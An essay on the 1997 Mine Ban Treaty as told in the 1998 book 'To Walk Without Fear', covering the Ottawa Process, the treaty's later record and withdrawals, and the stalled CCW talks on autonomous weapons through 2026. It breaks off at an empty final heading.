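# "To Walk Without Fear" (1998) and the landmine ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons

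## The book and the making of the 1997 landmine treaty

*To Walk Without Fear* is a collection of 21 chapters on the making of the Mine Ban Treaty, the 1997 convention that bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines (mines set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person). Maxwell Cameron, Robert Lawson and Brian Tomlin (1998) edited it for Oxford University Press, which published it about a year after governments signed the treaty in Ottawa. Part one covers the movement for a ban, with chapters on the Canadian, French and South African campaigns, the Red Cross, mine survivors and the mines' military usefulness. Part two covers the international response, including policy-making in Canada, the United States and Europe, and the text of the treaty. Academics wrote most of the last part, on legacies, which assesses the ban as a norm and the negotiations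 as a method.

Several authors had run the campaign or the negotiations they describe. Jody Williams and Stephen Goose helped lead the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations formed in 1992. Lawson, of the Canadian foreign ministry, and three fellow diplomats wrote the chapter on the negotiations they had steered. Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister who set the deadline for the treaty, wrote the closing chapter. Their closeness to events gives the book much of its detail, but also a slant. *Leaning on Wooden Crutches*, a review by Robin Collins, calls the book "for the most part, a celebratory anthology", though Collins was sympathetic to the campaign as co-chair of Mines Action Canada, its Canadian wing.

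The landmine treaty came about because an older forum, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), had failed to produce a ban. The CCW is a framework treaty, with 128 parties in 2026, and its rules for particular weapons are in separate protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Under the same rule, CCW talks have also stalled on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. Campaigners for a treaty on these weapons now compare the two cases for that reason.

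### What the CCW produced on mines

Protocol II of the CCW regulated how armies could use mines from 1980, but it did little for civilians in Afghanistan, Angola, Cambodia or Mozambique. In *Washington's response to the Ottawa Land Mines Process*, Kirkey lists observers' criticisms of the protocol, including that it had no means of verifying compliance, set no penalties for violators, and focused on use but did not cover production or stockpiling. France called for a review in 1993. The review conference met in Vienna in the autumn of 1995 and in Geneva in January and April 1996, and ended on 3 May 1996 with an amended protocol.

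The amended version put tighter controls on the use and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and a technical annex described which ones remained acceptable. It also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily" designed to explode at the presence of a person, so a government could argue that a munition with two purposes was primarily something else. Germany and more than 20 other delegations tried to prevent this by stating how they interpreted the word. Maslen and Herby, legal staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who sat on its delegation at the final negotiations, write in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that more than 40 states already favoured a total prohibition by then. Under the consensus rule, they could get nothing that the least willing party would not accept. Valerie Warmington and Celina Tuttle of Mines Action Canada write in their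 chapter that the rituals of traditional diplomacy had proved "only too effective in blocking substantive progress".

On 19 January 1996, while the review was still under way, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Mexico, Norway and Switzerland met with the ICRC and the ICBL to look for another way to ban landmines. They met again in April and May while the official talks continued. As the review closed, Canada announced that it would host a conference of states that wanted a ban.

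### How Canada came to set a deadline

Canada was an unlikely leader because in 1995 its defence ministry opposed a ban and the government would not adopt one even as a long-term goal. Tomlin's chapter explains the reversal with a model from the political scientist John Kingdon, in which an issue reaches the top of a government's agenda when a recognised problem, an available policy and a favourable political mood coincide. In a journal version of the chapter, published in *The Global Movement to Ban Landmines* (1998), an issue he edited, Tomlin recalls that officials had regarded mines as a "loser".

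On this account, André Ouellet, Axworthy's predecessor as foreign minister, saw a contradiction in Canada paying to clear mines abroad while armies kept laying new ones and Canada's own landmine policy stayed the same. The defence minister, David Collenette, blocked a proposal to destroy Canadian stockpiles. Then, through a clerical error, a list by the UN Secretary-General named Canada among the countries with a moratorium on exports, and Ouellet urged Collenette to make the list true. Collenette's officials advised against it because they saw the moratorium as a first step towards the foreign ministry gaining control of weapons policy.

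The argument shifted when Ouellet, answering a question from a member of Mines Action Canada, said it was his "personal view" that mines should be eliminated everywhere. Lawson, then a desk officer, faxed the transcript to the campaigners, who sent the minister's office so many congratulations on Canada's new policy that Ouellet could not easily retreat. Canada declared a moratorium on production, transfer and use on 17 January 1996. Tomlin writes that senior officials had "missed the issue almost completely". He attributes the change largely to a few people and to luck, but not every contributor tells it that way. Collins complains that Williams and Goose leave the Canadian campaign out of their chapter altogether.

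Canada's conference met in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996. *The Ottawa Process* (Collins 1998), a paper on the lessons for campaigners, reports that 74 states attended and 50 of them signed a declaration in favour of a ban at the earliest opportunity. The 50 included the United States, Britain and France, which suggests that the declaration demanded little. American officials had worked beforehand to keep it non-binding, and one State Department participant told Kirkey that even a deadline of 2000 for eliminating mines would have been "wholly artificial".

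Axworthy then closed the conference by inviting every government, without warning, to return to Ottawa and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Lawson and his co-authors write that the ICBL gave him a standing ovation, but that the invitation also drew a good deal of criticism from diplomats, including some who supported a ban, for its speed and the "unilateralist nature of Canada's gambit". Cameron writes that most of the campaigners were as stunned as the officials. According to Collins, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council opposed this route to a ban, though several said they would accept one from the CCW or the Conference on Disarmament, a 61-member negotiating body in Geneva that also works by consensus.

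### From Vienna to Brussels

The negotiations that followed, known as the Ottawa Process, ran for fourteen months outside both of those forums.

| Meeting | States present | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ottawa, 3–5 October 1996 | 74 | 50 signed the Ottawa Declaration; Axworthy set the deadline |
| Vienna, 12–14 February 1997 | 111 | Comments on Austria's first draft |
| Bonn, 24–25 April 1997 | 121 | Debate on verification, with opinion split |
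| Brussels, 24–27 June 1997 | 156 | 97 signed the Brussels Declaration |
| Oslo, 1–18 September 1997 | 90 participants, 32 observers | Treaty text adopted without a vote |
| Ottawa, 3–4 December 1997 | at least 122 | 122 signed the treaty |

A core group of governments steered the treaty process. Its first members were Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland, and Colombia joined over the winter. None was a great power, and the group extended well beyond Europe. Michael Dolan and Chris Hunt, in the journal version of their chapter on the negotiations, note that the states behind the ban were mostly traditional followers in world politics. They also warn that the process was more ambiguous than its admirers allow, and they examine how it competed with the CCW and the Conference on Disarmament in the months before Oslo.

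Austria took on the drafting. Its delegation brought a text to Ottawa in October 1996 but did not formally circulate it (Casey-Maslen 2010), and in November Austria sent it to governments around the world. In December the UN General Assembly urged states to pursue a ban "vigorously", by 155 votes to none with ten abstentions. When the first drafting meeting opened, governments already had a complete text and UN backing for a ban, so they could discuss articles instead of whether to begin.

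The removal of the word "primarily" shows how much a single drafter could do. Austria's first draft had copied the CCW definition, which included the word. In Vienna the ICRC and the ICBL asked for its removal, and governments were about evenly divided, which in the CCW would have left the wording unchanged. Over the following weeks the states most active in the process came to agree with the ICRC, and Austria took the word out of its second draft, dated 14 March 1997. To meet the concern behind the word, Austria added an exemption for anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine when someone tampers with it. Sweden and Britain hinted in Brussels that they might reopen the point.

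The two-day Bonn meeting dealt with verification, the issue most likely to disrupt the timetable. Germany wanted inspections close to those in disarmament treaties. Mexico initially opposed any verification, and the ICRC argued that earlier weapons bans had worked tolerably well without it and that establishing the norm should not be delayed. The meeting did not resolve the issue, but later drafts included a compromise. States report on their own mines each year, any party can ask another for clarification, and a majority of the parties can send a fact-finding mission.

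At the Brussels conference, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration limited to a few essentials, namely a comprehensive ban, the destruction of stockpiled and cleared mines, and international help with clearance. It left out help for victims and any absolute duty to clear mines already in the ground. Only states that signed could vote at the final conference, while others could attend only as observers. Governments therefore decided for themselves whether to take full part, and those that did had endorsed the goal of a ban before negotiating how to achieve it.

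### The Oslo conference

The conference opened on 1 September 1997 under Jakob Selebi, South Africa's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament. Velin's (1997) detailed report from the conference, *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, counted 90 full participants. China had stayed out of the whole process, and Russia, India and Pakistan took part only as observers. Norway had modelled the rules of procedure on those for the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Delegates would seek consensus and, if they failed, decide by a two-thirds majority. Austria's third draft was already the agreed basis, so anyone who wanted to change it had to win support for an amendment. Without consensus, an amendment needed 60 votes among the 90 delegations, and 31 votes against could block it.

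The United States tested this arrangement. In January 1997 the Clinton administration decided to pursue a ban only in the Conference on Disarmament, which included Russia and China, but the conference never began negotiating one. On 18 August, two weeks before Oslo, the administration announced that it would take part after all and seek changes (Leklem, *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*). The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, counted five parts in the package that U.S. delegates presented: an exception for Korea, a waiver for "mixed" mine systems, an optional nine-year delay, an opt-out clause, and permission to sign with reservations.

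The Korean exception would have exempted activities in support of a United Nations command wherever such a command had concluded a military armistice. It did not name Korea, but the Korean Peninsula was the only significant place that met this condition. Clinton regarded the mines along the demilitarised zone as a key part of the defence against a North Korean army of well over a million soldiers.

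For the waiver, American negotiators proposed adding the words "or near" to the draft's exception for anti-handling devices. The draft permitted these devices if they were part of an anti-vehicle mine, linked or attached to it, or underneath it. Some American anti-tank weapons scatter anti-vehicle mines together with anti-personnel mines, which are meant to keep soldiers from clearing the anti-vehicle mines. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, the added words would have kept three American systems legal, because their anti-personnel mines would have counted as anti-handling devices. One negotiator told Velin that the idea was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", and other delegates asked how close a device had to be to count as "near".

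The text that delegates adopted lets a party withdraw on six months' notice, but a party at war when that period ends stays bound until the war is over. Velin describes this clause as a right to leave the treaty when attacked, which is nearly the reverse.

Some states opposed the exceptions the United States wanted because they thought more exceptions would follow. Venezuela also wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and Maslen and Herby report that participants rejected a proposal of this kind because any such exception would undermine the whole treaty. Delegates told Velin that weakening the text for Washington would not bring in China and Russia, because they would not sign an unambiguous ban in any case. African states, including badly mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique, made up about a third of the participants and jointly opposed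 exceptions, which was enough to keep American amendments from reaching a two-thirds majority.

The outcome was still uncertain in the final days. Canada had shown some sympathy for the American position on Korea during the summer, and Axworthy had spoken publicly of transitional measures. On Tuesday 16 September the United States asked for a 24-hour suspension, and the plenary agreed. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late at night about dropping every American demand except a long deferral. Mines Action Canada issued a press release accusing its own government of selling out. According to the Arms Control Association, the American delegation gave up the geographic exception for Korea and asked instead for a nine-year deferral, which would have let the United States continue stockpiling mines there. *U.S. Will Not Sign Land Mine Ban* (1997), a US military news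 report published by DVIDS, lists both the Korean exception and the deferral as concessions sought. The other delegations rejected the American request. The United States withdrew on 17 September, and the plenary agreed the text that day and formally adopted it on the 18th.

The conference never held a vote, but the two-thirds rule still mattered because the Americans could see they would lose one and preferred to leave. The rule also changed what the chair could do in ordinary business. A participant told Velin that Selebi and his helpers could declare where the majority of views lay without showing that everybody agreed. The majority still compromised on how quickly states had to get rid of their mines, though not on the ban on using them. Austria's first draft had allowed one year to destroy stockpiles and five to clear minefields, and the final text allows four and ten, with extensions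 for clearance.

If the CCW's consensus rule had bound the 90 delegations on 17 September, the United States could have stayed and objected to the draft, and the others would have had to accept some version of its package or go home without a treaty. Williams and Goose write in their chapter that consensus would have "inevitably resulted in a greatly weakened document". As campaigners they had every reason to think so, and "inevitably" is a strong word for something nobody tried, but most of the evidence supports them. Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to meet some of the American demands, and Japan also wanted a deferral, so pressure for a compromise would have come from several countries. Consensus had also already produced a weak agreement on landmines, the amended protocol of May 1996.

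The draft's supporters needed both the admission test in Brussels and the two-thirds voting rule in Oslo. If all 156 states at the Brussels meeting had held votes in Oslo, a two-thirds majority would have required 104, seven more than the 97 states that signed the declaration. Some of the other states might have joined them, as the later signatures suggest, but the draft would have gone into the conference without a safe majority.

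People at the conference recognized the arrangement's drawbacks. One senior source complained to Velin that the provisions on definition and verification had cut off Russia, China and India, and that the text "tells others to go away". Axworthy answered that the pro-ban states had not been willing to concede whatever was needed to get the United States to join.

On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius ratified it at the signing. The treaty needed 40 ratifications to take effect, which it did on 1 March 1999. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign.

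## Why the landmine ban succeeded, according to the book and its critics

The voting rules in Oslo explain how supporters of a ban kept their text intact, but not why 122 governments were willing to sign it. *To Walk Without Fear* points to the partnership between governments and campaigners, a change in how people saw mines, and a stigma that some contributors expected to spread beyond the signatories. Each explanation has critics, including some of the book's contributors.

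### Partnership between governments and campaigners

Hynek's *Humanitarian Arms Control, Symbiotic Functionalism and the Concept of Middlepowerhood* recounts that the organisations that founded the ICBL cleared mines or gave medical help. They therefore had field experience that many diplomats lacked. National campaigns took that knowledge to their own governments. Mines Action Canada, whose members included Oxfam, CARE and Physicians for Global Survival, began attending government meetings in 1995 and used them to teach foreign ministry officials about the harm to civilians. Warmington and Tuttle write that earlier meetings had been "mutually frustrating events" at which both sides repeated fixed positions.

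Governments supplied money, legal authority and access. A Canadian official told Hynek that the foreign ministry had two million Canadian dollars for the Ottawa Process and spent it on conferences and meetings. Norway gave the ICBL an official seat at the Oslo negotiations, the first a non-governmental organisation had held in arms control talks. Warmington sat on the Canadian delegation. But campaigners had to wait in the hallway during some expert sessions.

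The campaigners had access to their partners but still criticised them. In July 1997 a Canadian official told Mines Action Canada that he could "perhaps" understand exceptions for places such as Korea and Cuba. According to Collins, Tuttle answered, "If you're thinking about blinking, you're going to blink!", and the group warned its members that governments might gut the treaty.

The Canadian government surveyed people at the signing conference and, in its summary of their answers, named cooperation between governments and non-governmental organisations as the key to success. This is weak evidence, because only 201 of about 2,400 people answered, most of them supporters of the treaty and fewer than 40 of them from Africa.

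In his chapter, Cameron argues that the partnership also made foreign policy more democratic, because it exposed policy to public scrutiny rather than because it widened participation. Nobody elected the campaigners, so they could not claim to represent citizens as a parliament does, but they could make officials defend their policies in public. In September 1995, for example, Mines Action Canada revealed an internal defence ministry document stating that Canada's only really important goal on mine transfers was an exemption from the American export moratorium.

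Other Canadian scholars were less impressed. Fen Hampson and Dean Oliver asked who had elected the non-governmental organisations, and David Lenarcic worried that policy had become beholden to "unaccountable special interest groups". Cameron replies that campaigners did not dictate policy to the government, since Axworthy's deadline surprised most of them too. Lawson's fax to the campaigners fits Cameron's account less well, because although it was a form of publicity, it was hardly open government.

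Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby, also writing in the book, doubt that the partnership changed much. They suggest that it gave military, political and economic interests a new way to pursue old ends. States gave up one weapon of dubious value, and nobody challenged their other weapons or their right to use force. Collins answers that the ICBL never set out to transform the state system and wanted an immediate response to a humanitarian crisis. That seems right, so Beier and Crosby are mostly criticising how little the treaty covers, and they don't dispute that the partnership helped produce it.

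Hynek disputes the usual causal story, in which a transnational movement defeated reluctant states. In his view, the decisive change came earlier, when the Canadian Liberal Party won the 1993 election on a programme that promised a broader definition of security and more consultation with citizens. Only after that, he argues, could campaigners get the government to listen. He calls the relationship between them "functional-symbiotic" because campaigners supplied knowledge, while the government funded them and gained international standing by using that knowledge. He interviewed officials and campaigners in 2006 and found no reason to think that the government had co-opted its partners.

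Hynek's argument explains the campaigners' access better than the ban itself, because the same Liberal government still opposed a ban in 1995, two years after the election. He accepts that the government changed its position because of Mines Action Canada. Iver Neumann, a Norwegian scholar, took a similar view of Norway at a 1999 meeting recorded in the Canadian Centre for Foreign Policy Development's *Report from the Conference on New Diplomacy* (1999). He called the story of a network pressuring a state too simple, because the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and even the Norwegian Afghanistan Committee, an aid group that had lost members to a mine, were all divided at some point.

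Partnership also explains some countries' positions better than others. Collins notes that campaign coalitions were weak or absent in a number of countries and played a much smaller role where the military dominated government. Many of the African states that opposed exceptions in Oslo probably did so more because of the mines in their own soil than because of lobbying at home.

### From protector of soldiers to killer of civilians

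In April 1995 Collenette, the Canadian defence minister, blamed the humanitarian problem on the "irresponsible and indiscriminate use" of mines. By that summer Mines Action Canada was arguing, as the ICRC did, that mines were indiscriminate however an army used them, because either a soldier or a child can set one off. If the weapon itself is the problem, only a ban will solve it. If the problem is improper use, governments should instead enforce better rules on use, which the CCW tried to do and which Lenarcic, Hampson and Oliver still preferred in 1998.

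The ICRC and the ICBL drew on two old principles of the laws of war, which forbid weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and weapons that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction. As evidence, they cited the number of victims, which Richard Price puts at 26,000 a year in his chapter. Many were injured long after the fighting had ended. Survivors showed what these injuries meant for individual people. Jerry White and Ken Rutherford, two Americans who had lost legs to mines, founded the Landmine Survivors Network and wrote the book's chapter on its part in the campaign.

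Armies could still reply that mines saved soldiers' lives. Robert Gard, a retired American lieutenant general, discussed the mines' military usefulness in the book, but the most influential answer was an ICRC booklet of March 1996, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* The ICRC commissioned it from military experts, and its signatories included Lewis MacKenzie, a retired Canadian major general. They examined 26 conflicts since 1940 and found none in which anti-personnel mines had played a major role in deciding the winner. They concluded that the mines' military usefulness was limited and questionable, and that the human suffering they caused outweighed it. The Canadian foreign ministry promoted the booklet as a military point of view, which helped it against the defence ministry.

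However, the finding about the 26 conflicts uses a strict test. Few individual weapons decide wars, and a minefield can delay an attack or protect a position without changing who wins. Sixteen senior American officers, including General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Senate that their forces needed self-destructing mines until a replacement existed. Collins found little evidence that the Canadian defence ministry changed its mind either. The booklet seems to have worked mainly by giving ministers expert support for overruling their generals.

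Ministers could do that because the stakes were low. At the 1999 conference, Cameron said that anti-personnel mines had never been strategically important, did little to change the balance of power between states, and were used more in civil wars than in wars between countries. William Maley said there that lobbying worked in Australia partly because civilian leaders did not see keeping the mines as a fundamental aim. A government that signed gave up something its army could mostly replace or do without, and got credit at home and abroad in return. The Canadian disarmament campaigner Doug Roche contrasted mines with nuclear weapons, which major governments consider central to their security.

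The pattern of signatures fits this explanation. The United States stayed out largely over Korea, and two other countries that did not sign, India and Pakistan, had fought each other across a land border. Norway is a partial exception, because it became one of the treaty's main sponsors despite its border with Russia and resistance from its defence establishment. The low military value of landmines therefore made the ban easier to accept, and the campaign gave governments a reason to act.

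### Stigma beyond the treaty

Lenarcic thought it unrealistic to expect a moral appeal to win over the states that had refused to sign. Price, who had written a major study of the taboo on chemical weapons, argues in the book that a norm can restrain such states anyway. His example is the United States, which had not signed but had committed itself to stop using mines in Korea by 2006. He accepts that a ban is hard to verify because anyone with a workshop can make a crude mine, but he thinks workshops are unlikely to match the industrial output that created the crisis. He also warns against demanding perfect compliance and proposes judging the norm by how far it reduces the 26,000 casualties a year.

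If Price is right, states outside the treaty should use and trade fewer mines, and casualties should fall, even though some governments break the rule. The early signs were good. Lawson wrote that the international trade had shrunk radically, at least for a time, and that Russia had stopped making 90 per cent of its mine models and would destroy 500,000 mines by the end of 1998.

For about 25 years, American conduct supported Price's argument. The United States never joined the treaty, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, it produced no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more for mine clearance than any other country. Then in 2024 it sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The association expects President Trump's policy to further complicate efforts against landmines. Stigma probably contributed to the long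 restraint, though the United States also fought no war in that period against an army likely to overrun its positions.

Russia's record counts against his argument, because it has used mines extensively in Ukraine despite any it destroyed in the 1990s. The evidence on mine use comes mainly from Landmine Monitor, the ICBL's yearly report. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story on the latest edition, lists new mine use by Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran, which are outside the treaty, and by Ukraine, which belongs to it. Armed groups used mines in 12 more countries, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria.

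Four governments are a small share of the roughly 35 outside the treaty, but most of the others were not fighting the kind of war in which armies lay mines. States also still held stockpiles of millions of anti-personnel mines, according to an estimate in a June 2026 UN human rights report described in DevelopmentAid's *UN report warns of persistent anti-personnel mine use and urges treaty adherence* (2026).

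The record is better on casualties, the measure Price uses, but harder to interpret. Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, roughly a quarter of Price's figure of 26,000. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one was a broad estimate, while the Monitor counts recorded cases and includes victims of other unexploded munitions. The trend since the treaty took effect is less encouraging. The news site Common Dreams gives the Monitor's total from 1999 to 2024 as 165,724, or about 6,400 a year, so casualties in 2025 were above average. They were also 10 per cent higher than in 2024, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), published by the British mine clearance charity MAG.

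About half of the casualties in 2025 were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and its opponents are laying mines. Syria's figure rose by more than half, largely because people returned to contaminated land after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Casualties therefore depend on decisions armies made years ago and on clearance, as well as on how much restraint armies show now. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026), a Norwegian news report, says that 22 treaty members cleared 388 square kilometres in 2025, 18 per cent less than the year before, although Croatia finished its clearance after almost 30 years.

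### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland were the first states to leave the treaty. All five said in the spring of 2025 that they would leave, and blamed the danger from Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They were still completing the legal process on 1 December 2025. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Poland was the last to leave, on 20 February 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad, citing the charity Norwegian People's Aid, reports that Poland plans to buy nearly 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers and that Finland intends to make one million from 2028. Lithuania also plans to produce mines.

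Axworthy and Louise Arbour, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, defended the treaty in *Ottawa Treaty crucially important to reinforcing Canada's resolve and protecting civilian lives* (2025) on 4 April, the International Day for Action against Landmines. Mark Hiznay, an editor of Landmine Monitor, argued in its press release (Landmine Monitor, 2025) that states that use mines can need decades and enormous resources to clear them and help the victims. Raymond Johansen, who heads Norwegian People's Aid, told Norwegian reporters that anti-personnel mines have very limited value in modern war and hit almost only civilians.

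Johansen repeats the argument of 1996, which five governments have now rejected. These governments face a large land army and expect mines to slow it down. Their rejection shows that the judgement about the mines' military value depended on circumstances, though it does not prove the governments right. In 1997 many European governments could treat a Russian invasion as remote, so the mines looked dispensable.

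Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member at war remains bound until the war ends. It announced on 29 June 2025 that it was abandoning the treaty, which The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) reported as a withdrawal. In July it told the United Nations that it was suspending its obligations for the duration of the war. Military analysts said the step could help slow Russian advances. Ukraine argues, according to UN News (2025), that a state may suspend certain treaty obligations while it fights an international armed conflict.

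Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban unlawful, and Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts also reject it. At the end of 2026, Ukraine considers its obligations suspended, while the UN and other members still hold it to them. The dispute matters in practice because the Monitor found signs that Ukraine used mines again in 2024 and 2025, some apparently dropped by drones. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) calls this use a grave breach.

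Price's argument allows for violations, especially by a country under invasion, and Ukraine has at least tried to justify itself in legal terms. The five withdrawals are harder for him to explain. These governments had accepted the norm for years, and now they announce, without apparent embarrassment, plans to make mines. They left lawfully, which suggests they took the treaty seriously as law, but a strong stigma should have made the weapon itself hard to defend in public.

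The damage has not yet spread far. The treaty had 166 members in 2025 and has 162 now, because five states left and one joined. Lebanon joined in 2026, in the middle of an armed conflict, and Norway has stayed in despite its border with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the casualties of 2025 to new use, production and acquisition of mines, but the five states that left were still bound by the treaty for nearly all of that year, so any casualties from their decisions would come later.

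## How the talks on autonomous weapons stalled in Geneva

While five countries were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, diplomats in Geneva were trying to agree on the first international rules for autonomous weapon systems. They met in the CCW, whose consensus rule had blocked a ban on mines. The latest of the CCW's five protocols, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

The parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, the year campaigners launched Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty on them. Informal meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. The parties then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 non-binding guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that accountability cannot pass to a machine. At the Sixth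 Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but others, including Russia, India and the United States, did not. The conference could agree only that the experts should keep meeting.

### The expert group's mandate and the chair's draft

In 2023 the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of voluntary guidelines. The elements were the parts that any such document would need, such as a definition and rules on human control. Governments that wanted a treaty could therefore work on the same text as governments that opposed one, and they put off deciding whether it would become a treaty.

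The group met for 30 days over three years, with Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands as chair. From the second session of 2024 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised as the talks went on. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots. That November, 44 states expressed the same view in a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting. The meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

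The draft followed what diplomats call a two-tier approach. It would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use lawfully, for example because nobody can predict or limit their effects, and let armies keep the rest on conditions such as human control, testing and legal review. The Mine Ban Treaty is simpler, because it prohibits every weapon that meets its definition. A definition based on selecting and attacking targets can cover a ship's defences against missiles as well as a drone that hunts people, and few governments would give up those defences.

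The difficulty is deciding which autonomous weapons to ban. In a working paper for the group's final session, the ICRC (2026) asked for a ban on those designed or used to target people, and for the others to be restricted to targets that are military by nature. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has also called for a ban on systems that target people, and on those that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

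### What the parties agreed on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its report by consensus on the last day of its mandate. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". For the first time, the parties had an agreed description of the weapons they were discussing. The chair's draft from the previous December, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), had described them as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

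Before the adoption, in den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the final wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting, the chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. Leaving them out avoids the loophole that the word "primarily" had opened in the CCW's 1996 definition of an anti-personnel mine.

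The chair also distinguished between personnel choosing a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and personnel naming only a class of targets and leaving the system to decide which objects in that class to attack. In the second case, the system still counts as autonomous. Colombia and Ireland later said that the chair's explanation should accompany the definition in future work, presumably because they expect other governments to read the definition more narrowly.

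The parties agreed that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the laws of war. They listed measures to reduce risks, including bias, and required that people be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects. They repeated the 2019 principle that accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Much of the detail had gone, however. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil, Ireland and Norway regretted the loss of wording on reliable, predictable and traceable weapons, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil said every earlier version had contained it, and Ireland said it was in the chair's text of 5 June. But Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reported that some participants had complained in January that part of this language was missing.

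The final report also lacked a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, which the ICRC said had found broad support throughout the talks. It left out the ban on targeting people that the ICRC had asked for as well. Ireland regretted that the report did not require new legal reviews after a system is modified and gave no role to ethics. Norway had wanted a human to authorise significant changes to a weapon's mission or targets.

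Austria blamed last-minute changes from "a few delegations". NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting, identifies them as the American and Russian delegations, citing documents the newspaper saw and three people familiar with the talks. The American delegate instead told the preparatory meeting that the group had run out of time on some issues, including reviews of modified weapons. That may be true of reviews, which France also wanted to discuss further, but it is a poor explanation for dropping language on predictability that had been in the June draft.

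France and Spain said the two-tier approach had survived, while Cuba said it had not. The report still contains prohibitions from the first tier, but they mostly forbid what was already illegal. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the report reflects obligations a state already has. The ICRC criticized the report for recalling general rules without turning them into guidance for the people who build and use these weapons.

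### How many states want a treaty

Counts of support for a treaty range from 76 states to 163 because they measure different things. The broadest counts are votes in the UN General Assembly, where every member can vote on these resolutions twice, first in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then in plenary. In 2023 the committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions, and the plenary passed it by 152 to four, with 11 abstentions. In 2024 the committee voted 161 to three, with 13 abstentions, and the plenary voted 166 to three, with 15 abstentions.

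Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called that year's resolution "a modest approach" because it only asked the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The 2026 resolution asked for more, calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", and it gained votes in committee.

| Measure | Date | Count |
|---|---|---|
| First Committee vote on completing the elements | 6 November 2025 | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstentions |
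| First Committee vote on advancing to negotiations | 29 October 2026 | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstentions |
| States ready to negotiate on the expert group's draft | 4 September 2026 | 76, of which 70 are CCW parties |
| States that have expressed general support for a binding instrument since monitoring began | September 2026 | 130 |
| States backing a binding instrument halfway through the Review Conference | November 2026 | 98 |

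A vote for a resolution commits a government to very little, and the resolution of 2026 asked for "an instrument", which need not be a treaty. The figure of 76 is the most relevant to the CCW, since 70 of its 128 parties is a majority. But Automated Decision Research points out that these states were endorsing versions under discussion between May 2025 and the start of the last session, before the final deletions. The figure of 98 comes from the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. It is lower than the 130, probably because it covers a single conference, while the 130 accumulated over years.

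Support is weaker among the countries most active in the talks. Of the 26 most active at the expert group's March 2026 session, Automated Decision Research found that 13 favoured a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the five votes against the 2026 resolution. Two of the largest military powers now openly oppose the goal, whereas no state voted against the General Assembly's landmine resolution of December 1996, which passed by a similar majority.

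### What the military powers want

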